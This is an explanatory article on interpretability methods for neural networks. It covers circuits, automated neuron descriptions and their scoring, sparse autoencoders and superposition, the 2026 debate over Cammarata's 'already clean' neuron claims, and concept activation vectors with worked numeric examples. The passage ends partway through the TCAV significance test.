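# Circuits, neuron descriptions and concept activation vectors: what they explain about neural networks and where they fail

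## What the three tools explain, and when an explanation is faithful

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. It is needed because developers choose the training data and procedure, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Someone who has the weights can inspect every one and still not know what the network computes.

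Early interpretability work was largely manual. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier called AlexNet and saw edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Others soon examined language networks neuron by neuron and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. More systematic methods followed, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into components and then work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept they have in mind, such as stripes, and search the network for whatever corresponds to it. Neuron description belongs to reverse engineering and concept activation vectors to the concept-based approach. Circuit analysis has elements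 of both, since the researcher picks the task in advance and then takes the network apart.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, scores a photograph for each of a thousand classes, including zebra. The photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron on that photograph. For an input x, the activations at layer l form a list f_l(x) of m numbers, or equivalently a point in m-dimensional space. In an image network, a layer's neurons sit in a grid of width w, height h and c channels, so m = w × h × c. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the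 highest logit is the network's prediction.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. It is a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, a university lecture, gives its size as 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all. Every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds to it:

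new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the neuron block

The neuron block works on one position at a time, while attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that which positions a head copies from can be analyzed separately from what it copies. They treat the residual stream as a channel that does no processing, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

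Elhage and colleagues found two attention heads in small two-layer transformers that work together through the residual stream to continue a repeated sequence, which neither could do alone. Suppose a text contains token A followed by B, and later A again. At B's position, a head in the first layer records in the stream that the preceding token was A. At the second A, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, matches that record and copies B forward, which raises B's score as the next token.

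### What each tool claims

A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that a particular subset of the network's components and connections produces a behaviour, and that the rest contributes little to it. Usually the claim also assigns each part a role, as with the two heads just described. The parts may be neurons, heads, whole layers, or units that a second network has learned. Researchers usually test the claim by ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with zero, an average, or values from another input, and measuring how much of the performance remains.

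A neuron description is a phrase in ordinary language, such as "striped textures", that describes what makes a unit active. People or language models typically write it after looking at the inputs that activate the unit most. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a good description would also cover the unit's downstream effects, but the most common method uses only inputs.

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) start from the user's examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of a concept and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart at one layer. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For each image of a class, they then check whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the class's logit. The TCAV score is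 the share of images for which it would, so it describes the network's sensitivity to a concept that a person chose.

All three can address the same behaviour. Suppose GoogLeNet labels a photograph a zebra.

| Tool | What a researcher might report | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | These edge detectors feed these stripe detectors, which produce most of the zebra logit | Whether the same parts do the work on unusual photographs |
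| Neuron description | This neuron in a middle layer responds to black and white stripes | Whether the zebra logit depends on the neuron at all |
| Concept activation vector | A step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for most zebra photographs | Which neurons carry the stripes, and what else raises the logit |

The last row reports a published result. Kim and colleagues found that "striped" was the most important of the textures they compared for the zebra class. The other two rows are invented examples of such reports. The three reports are compatible, but none implies the others. For example, a neuron could respond only to stripes while the zebra logit depends entirely on other neurons.

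### Features as directions, and superposition

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Minneker illustrates this with a neuron that is active for "France", "cheese" and "revolution". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Early researchers treated the neuron as the natural unit to describe, but finding polysemantic neurons led much of the field to look for another unit. Some researchers now dispute how polysemantic neurons are.

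The usual candidate is a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons written as a vector in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and according to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction. Two features that occur together then appear as the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature appears as a longer vector. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features work this way, from the strong version, that all features do. The strong version is false for at least some models. CAVs and steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output) both rely on the weak version.

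If features are directions, a network can hold more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap. This is the superposition hypothesis. For example, two neurons can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation's projection is 1 onto that feature's direction and −0.5 onto each of the others. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes both false readings. When the first two features occur together, each at strength 1, the projection onto each of their directions is 0.5, half the true strength. The arrangement works as long as features seldom coincide, which is why the hypothesis requires each feature to be rare. The overlap also makes both neurons polysemantic, meaning that each changes with more than one feature.

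To undo the overlap, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the version that Minneker gives, an encoder computes strengths z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

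The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the strengths, so that most entries of z end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, which researchers describe in words as they do neurons.

The learned directions may not be the ones the network itself uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder of 16 million directions. The model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The directions also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on chat text had a good direction for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general text tended not to. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is a true account of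 how networks store features or only a useful one.

### Present, used, complete

Three claims about a network that recognizes zebras are easy to confuse. The first is that its activations contain information about stripes, so someone could tell from them whether a photograph shows stripes. The second is that the network uses this information, so changing it would change the zebra logit. The third, and by far the strongest, is that the network uses only stripes to recognize zebras, so the mane, the outline of the body and the grass in the background make no difference.

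Researchers establish that a property is present in a model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from them. The classifier behind a CAV is a probe. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the input to a deterministic model constrains every activation that follows, so a probe recovers information that was already in the input. A powerful enough probe will find almost any property of the input that the layers have not discarded, including properties that the task does not require. Transformers make such properties easier to find because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers wrote, whether or not a later layer needs it.

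*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model represents the expertise of its conversation partner, which it had to infer. A probe could read this property best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. The same change began to affect the output only near layer 36, where probes found little. The evidence comes from one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so the layer numbers should not be generalised, but it shows that the most readable layer need not be the one that affects the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that the right answer can be readable inside a model even when the model gets it wrong. On trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. The probe was trained on correct answers, so this does not show that the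 model could easily have done better.

Even within a single layer, the features a probe relies on can differ from those that influence the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that split activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by their weight in a probe and once by how strongly the model's preference between "true" and "false" responds to them. Many of the features that the probe relied on had little influence on the answer. Some influenced both the probe and the answer, so a probe may well identify something the network uses, but probing alone cannot establish this.

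Completeness is harder still to establish, because it is a claim about everything outside the explanation. Showing that stripes affect how a network classifies zebras doesn't rule out that the mane matters too. If removing a component has no effect on the output, the component may still have been in use, because networks sometimes contain backup components that take over when another one fails. A proposed circuit is meant to be complete for its task, and a neuron description should cover everything that activates the neuron. CAVs aren't meant to be complete, because they test only the concepts somebody thought of.

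### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will give plausible reasons for a model's predictions, but nothing ties those reasons to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation will mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning.

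Readers are poor at noticing when an explanation is unfaithful. Kim and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with captions written into them, then tested the classifiers on photographs without captions to learn whether each had relied on the image or the caption. They showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier's score is most sensitive to, and asked how much the image and the caption had each mattered. People drew the right conclusion 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

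Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it. Nobody has a record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers use proxies, such as deleting the words that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results on different tasks and models. Any proxy should at least be able to show that an explanation is unfaithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this requirement to models trained to put another model's activations into words. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news"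 is highly plausible, but it becomes testable only when someone uses it to predict what the model would do under an intervention and checks the prediction.

An explanation can't be expected to be perfectly faithful, because it is shorter than the computation it explains and so leaves something out. Someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" more narrowly, for the share of the full model's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. This measures only agreement in output under one kind of ablation, so a circuit can score well even when the explanation of what its parts do is wrong.

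### What each kind of evidence can establish

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by the three levels of a ladder from the theory of causation, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. Observation can show that activations at some layer predict refusal, but not that the layer produces it, since an earlier layer might be causing both the activations and the refusal. Intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that the result will hold for a new trick for getting around refusals. The highest level covers claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt had the activations been different, and Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims unverifiable without controlled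 data. Automatic neuron descriptions normally supply observational evidence and circuits supply interventional evidence, though authors often word their conclusions as if they had evidence from the next level up.

TCAV depends on gradients, which fall between observation and intervention. A gradient gives the effect of an infinitely small change, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that it can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one, such as removing a concept. Random pictures also yield a CAV, so Kim and colleagues typically train each vector 500 times against fresh random examples and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent across runs. This check can catch results that are due to chance in sampling, but not bias in the concept pictures, which distorts every run in the same way.

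Two other kinds of evidence concern the methods more than any single explanation. First, researchers can build a network whose workings they know, for instance by compiling a short program into its weights, and check whether a tool recovers the program. Success shows that the tool can work, but it may not work on networks that learned their solutions in training. Second, mathematical proofs can establish what is recoverable in principle. Joshi and colleagues cite results showing that no method can recover a system's underlying variables from unlabelled observations without further assumptions, so any guarantee for a tool depends on whether its assumptions hold.

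The last kind is practical use. Sharkey and colleagues set the highest standard here, a fair comparison with other methods on real tasks, and few interpretability tools have met it consistently. Meeting it would show that a tool is useful, but not necessarily that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Every explanation would be false, but users would still make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the odd ones.

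## Describing a neuron from the inputs that activate it

Most neuron descriptions rest on observation alone. Someone writes a phrase that covers the inputs on which a neuron is most active, and a researcher can then check whether the phrase predicts the neuron's activation on inputs that weren't used to write it. Without that check, the phrase only describes a handful of examples.

In image networks the phrase can come from a fixed list. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) used photographs in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. It measured how far the regions where a neuron was most active overlapped with each labelled concept, and gave the neuron the label with the greatest overlap if that overlap passed a minimum. Anyone can repeat the measurement and get the same label. But the label has to be on the list, so a neuron that responds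 to pointed outlines may get the name of whichever listed object is most often pointed.

### Explainer, simulator and scorer

No list covers everything a neuron in a language model might respond to. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) therefore used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to write free-form descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 307,200 neurons. One copy of GPT-4, the explainer, receives passages in which a neuron is active, together with its activations, and writes a short description. Another copy, the simulator, receives the description and some passages without the activations, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when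 they have no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron has the following activations on a five-token passage, and the explainer has described it as "words for ships". All the numbers are invented.

| Token | The | old | ship | left | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The true activations average 3 and the simulated ones 2.4. Multiplying each pair of deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives 48. The squared deviations add up to 56 for the true activations and 57.2 for the simulated ones, so the correlation is

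48 / √(56 × 57.2) ≈ 0.85

The simulator correctly predicted the peak at "ship" but predicted little activity at "harbour", where the neuron is quite active. Suppose the explainer had instead written "the word 'ship'" and the simulator had predicted 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. This description misses "harbour" but still scores about 0.75. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the true activations that the prediction accounts for after the best linear rescaling. That share is 72% for "words for ships" and 56% for "the word 'ship'".

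Bills and colleagues counted a neuron as explained, by their most generous measure, if its description captured more than about half of the variation in its activation. Both descriptions in the example would meet this threshold, but only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.7%) did.

The choice of passages also makes it easier for a description to score well. Simulation scoring usually mixes the passages that activate a neuron most with passages drawn at random. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that this biases the score, and that researchers accept the bias because simulating hundreds of passages per neuron would take a lot of compute. The most activating passages make up a far larger share of the scored sample than of ordinary text, so a description that fits only those passages can get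 a high score.

A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may have no concise meaning, the explainer may have missed the meaning it has, or the simulator may have failed to apply a good description. Bills and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by comparing GPT-4's descriptions with ones that human contractors wrote, having descriptions revised, and varying the size of the explaining and simulating models. They also noticed that the descriptions were overly broad. Because the explainer and the simulator can both fail, the 1.7% reflects the whole procedure, and the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons that someone could describe by other means may be higher.

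### What the strongest examples leave out

Even a high score may hold only for the kind of text the passages came from. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a unit in BERT, a language model from Google, that seemed to mean different things on different datasets. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this work among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons.

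Suppose a neuron responds to any sentence that ties a person to a year. The sentences that activate it most would be about births and deaths in an encyclopedia, and about directors and release dates in a collection of film reviews. A researcher who used only the encyclopedia would describe the neuron too narrowly. Finding the mistake would require a different kind of text, because new passages from the same encyclopedia would seem to confirm the description.

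A similar problem arises within a single dataset, because a neuron's weaker activations can follow a different pattern from its strongest ones. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were concise and fitted those examples, but did not cover the rest. When they sampled evenly across ten bands of activation strength, some descriptions became too broad to mean much. The choice of examples therefore affects whether a neuron looks specific or vague, and no choice is neutral.

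A description based on inputs can also miss a neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron raises the score of the token "John". Someone who saw only the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An earlier automated description, written from the neuron's activations, does not mention John.

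### Descriptions for millions of features

A model with a few hundred thousand neurons can have sparse autoencoders with millions of features, each of which needs its own description. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline to generate these descriptions. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through two language models, recorded when each feature was active, and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples per feature, each 32 tokens long. They estimated that generating descriptions costs $200 per million features. Using short examples saves money, but they expect the pipeline to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text.

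Ten million tokens was a small sample for some features. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features were active at most 200 times in that sample, and 15% were never active. On another collection of text, closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active. As with the BERT unit, what a feature appears to do, if anything, depends on the text a researcher uses.

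Simulation took too much compute at this scale, and Paulo and colleagues also thought it measured the wrong thing. A typical feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so a useful description should above all distinguish the contexts that activate it from those that don't. The team proposed four scores that test this and require less compute.

In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Comparing the two scores can show what a description leaves out. For example, "the word 'return'" may score well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but poorly on detection if the feature is active only when "return" appears in a financial context.

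Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts a passage when given the description. This improvement should be larger for passages that activate the feature. Embedding scoring uses a model to convert the description and the passages into vectors, then measures whether the activating passages lie closer to the description than the others do. When that model is small, embedding scoring is the fastest of the four methods, which makes it possible to test more of the activation range. Fuzzing agrees most closely with simulation, and surprisal agrees least with the other scores.

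These scores give little information about how strongly a feature is active. Good results on a balanced test can also be misleading for rare features. Suppose a description matches every passage that activates a feature and only 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would be right 99.5% of the time. But if the feature is active in one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text, the description would match about 100 passages that don't activate the feature for every one that does.

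Some features have no simple description in terms of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation but activates in contexts that follow no simple pattern. Its description got a detection score of only 0.6. They added a fifth score for such features, based on intervening on the feature and describing how the model's text changes.

### The cat-and-car neuron

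All this work on autoencoders assumes that neurons are a poor unit to describe. The best-known evidence came from a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and it became the standard illustration of polysemanticity.

Cammarata, who also started the project that led to the 1.7% figure, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

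With enough searching, a person can find a common property in almost any two pictures, so the cats and cars are weak evidence for the description "V shape". The neuron's behavior on other pictures is better evidence. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, while a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. A reader could predict most of these results from "V shape" but none from "cats and cars".

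The new description may still be incomplete. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. If it responds more to a cat's face than to an equally pointed flame, the shape accounts for only part of its activation.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. Under superposition, a neuron would respond to things that really are unrelated.

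Cammarata gives another example of a neuron whose inputs only seemed unrelated. This neuron, in a large language model, was active mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He thinks that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer's understanding more than the neuron itself. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might mistakenly call a direction that tracks entropy polysemantic, because it would rise both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix at a constant temperature.

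### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Hindustan Times separately reports that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning.

A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In Qwen3-32B, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative might count as a single polysemantic neuron in an audit of neurons, but it counts as two units with one meaning each in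 an audit of poles.

| Figure | What the researchers counted | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | All neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 wrote a description that let GPT-4 predict more than about half of the variation in activation |
| About 70% | 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL | One main meaning, in Cammarata's estimate with newer AI tools |
| About 90% | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, possibly with related offshoots |

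Only the figures for GPT-2 XL concern the same model, and even they measure different things. A neuron with one main meaning can fail the simulation test if GPT-4 describes it badly or its weaker activations are hard to predict, while a neuron with several meanings can pass if one of them dominates the scored passages. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and a different criterion, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The rise to 90% also involves another model and another unit. thezvi makes the same point about the jump from 1.7% to 90% in *I Can See Everything*, a largely favourable review of the essay.

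The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor is willing to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who counts these will find more meanings than one who looks only at the strongest activations. The figure depends on the auditing tool as well. Some of the neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text. Considering only strong activations in small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He says that any single score is only a rough guide, and that he kept one in because early readers wanted a number.

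### What the critics dispute

Cammarata labels the essay a working hypothesis. Some readers were less cautious, including an OpenAI employee who thought people might remember it as a major moment in the history of science. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to a post that thezvi quotes, Leo Gao was among the researchers who thought the essay was merely fine.

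Nanda objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows how people can disagree about this. Given how the neuron developed, "do it yourself" can be seen as an offshoot of "diy". But the neuron still has two meanings, because someone interpreting its activation on a particular sentence has to consider both the pair of letters and the idea of home repairs.

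According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Combinations of neurons could also matter in ways that their separate descriptions don't suggest. Even if the 90% were exact, a description could still be incomplete, because a neuron with one main function can have other, rarer ones.

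*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because someone could know the main job of each neuron without understanding most of the model's workings, just as someone could have a dictionary without knowing what a particular book says.

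### The companion paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. The paper claims that few neurons matter at any one time, that each neuron has few roles, and that short descriptions predict what neurons do.

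In a test of how many neurons matter, setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero at every step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its activation range. This suggests that weak activations, which descriptions based on strong examples neglect, have little effect. However, many small effects can add up, and an average over ordinary text can hide large effects on unusual passages.

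The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. The Goodfire researchers had kept 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, and had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Ordinary models, in which every token passes through all the neurons, needed a larger share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest, so there are more neurons to explain for each prediction.

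To count a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Because they group activations by what the network does with them, this evidence is less open than the essay's audits to the objection that roles are defined too loosely. The method still requires deciding when two activations belong to the same mode.

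AI agents then wrote descriptions by running experiments on the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing, though not from passages about Utah. In a stricter test, a model predicted strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

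The agents also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This partly addresses the problem of the BERT unit, since a description that only summarised one dataset would be unlikely to produce stronger examples than the dataset contains. It shows that the neuron responds to what the description covers, but can't rule out that it also responds to other things.

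testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, praises the work but recalls why researchers took up this kind of interpretability. They wanted to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. For that purpose, a description that is right on nearly all ordinary text may still be wrong where it matters, and a rare mode such as the tornado one could be the important one.

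### Do neurons store features in superposition?

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features. Feature A raises the activation of both neurons, while feature B raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions of A and B are at right angles, so a change of coordinates separates them perfectly. Superposition requires more features than neurons, so no change of coordinates can separate them all perfectly.

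The many observations of mixed neurons therefore can't settle the matter. In a small language model with a single layer, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Raters gave the median neuron in that model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, as Cammarata acknowledges. It is hard to see what the four kinds of text have in common. The same was once true of cats and cars, but Cammarata would need to find the shared property before the neuron could support his view.

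His strongest evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret. After he added later architectural improvements, keeping the training data and model size the same, 99–100% were easy to interpret. If neurons had mixed concepts because there were too few of them, they should still have done so in a network of the same size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had coarse neurons, such as one for all cars, while large versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Under superposition, the small versions should have had neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. However, these are one researcher's judgements of an image classifier, and language models have far more to represent.

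Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. They thought this stored the feature in a form that later neurons could recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Research on the same network's early layers gives some support to the other side. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders that found detectors for curves no individual neuron seemed to cover, and that split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. Problems in the late layers can't explain these results, but they don't prove superposition either. A curve whose angle falls between those of two neighbouring detectors may activate both a little, and an autoencoder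 with many directions can divide a coarse neuron into finer parts even if those parts are closely related.

For language models, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This makes it easier to interpret a neuron's effect on a particular prompt. It is weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis, because that hypothesis also requires that features sharing neurons rarely occur together.

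## Measuring dependence on a concept with concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept and measures the network's dependence on it, whereas a neuron description starts from a unit in the network and ends with a phrase. TCAV requires no retraining, and the analyst doesn't need to know which neurons respond to the concept.

### From example pictures to a score

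Kim and colleagues can test concepts that aren't among the network's classes, and the example pictures can come from outside its training data. For one class, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

The linear classifier takes f_l(x), the list of picture x's activations at the chosen layer l, and learns weights w and a number b such that w · f_l(x) + b is positive for the concept pictures and negative for the random ones. The separation is rarely perfect, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy at 80–95%. Dividing w by its length gives the CAV, v, which is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.

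The analyst now turns to photographs of the class under study, such as zebras. For each photograph x, with activations a = f_l(x), the directional derivative of the class's logit along the CAV is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [logit(a + εv) − logit(a)] / ε = ∇logit(a) · v

The gradient ∇logit(a) lists how fast the logit changes with each neuron in the layer. Its dot product with v is the rate of change when all the neurons move together in the CAV's direction. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which this rate is positive:

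TCAV = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the analyst has four zebra photographs. All the numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 |
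| 4 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.04 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score uses only the signs of the derivatives, so the fourth photograph, with a derivative of 0.04, counts as much as the second, with 0.7. If the third gradient were (−4, 0.5), its derivative would be −2 and the average over the four photographs would be negative, but the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues point out this limitation and say that one could use a measure that includes the sizes. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) explain in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the signs of derivatives near zero can flip from one run to the next, which makes the score less stable.

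### Ruling out chance

A CAV trained on two random sets of pictures represents no concept, but its TCAV score can still be high. If the gradients for most zebra photographs are similar, almost any direction will raise the logit for most of them or lower it for most, so a random vector may score close to 1 or close to 0. The average over many random vectors is still 0.5, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely.

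This is why Kim and colleagues repeat the training with fresh random pictures. If the n runs have a mean score T and a standard deviation s, they calculate

t = (T − 0.5) / (s / √n)

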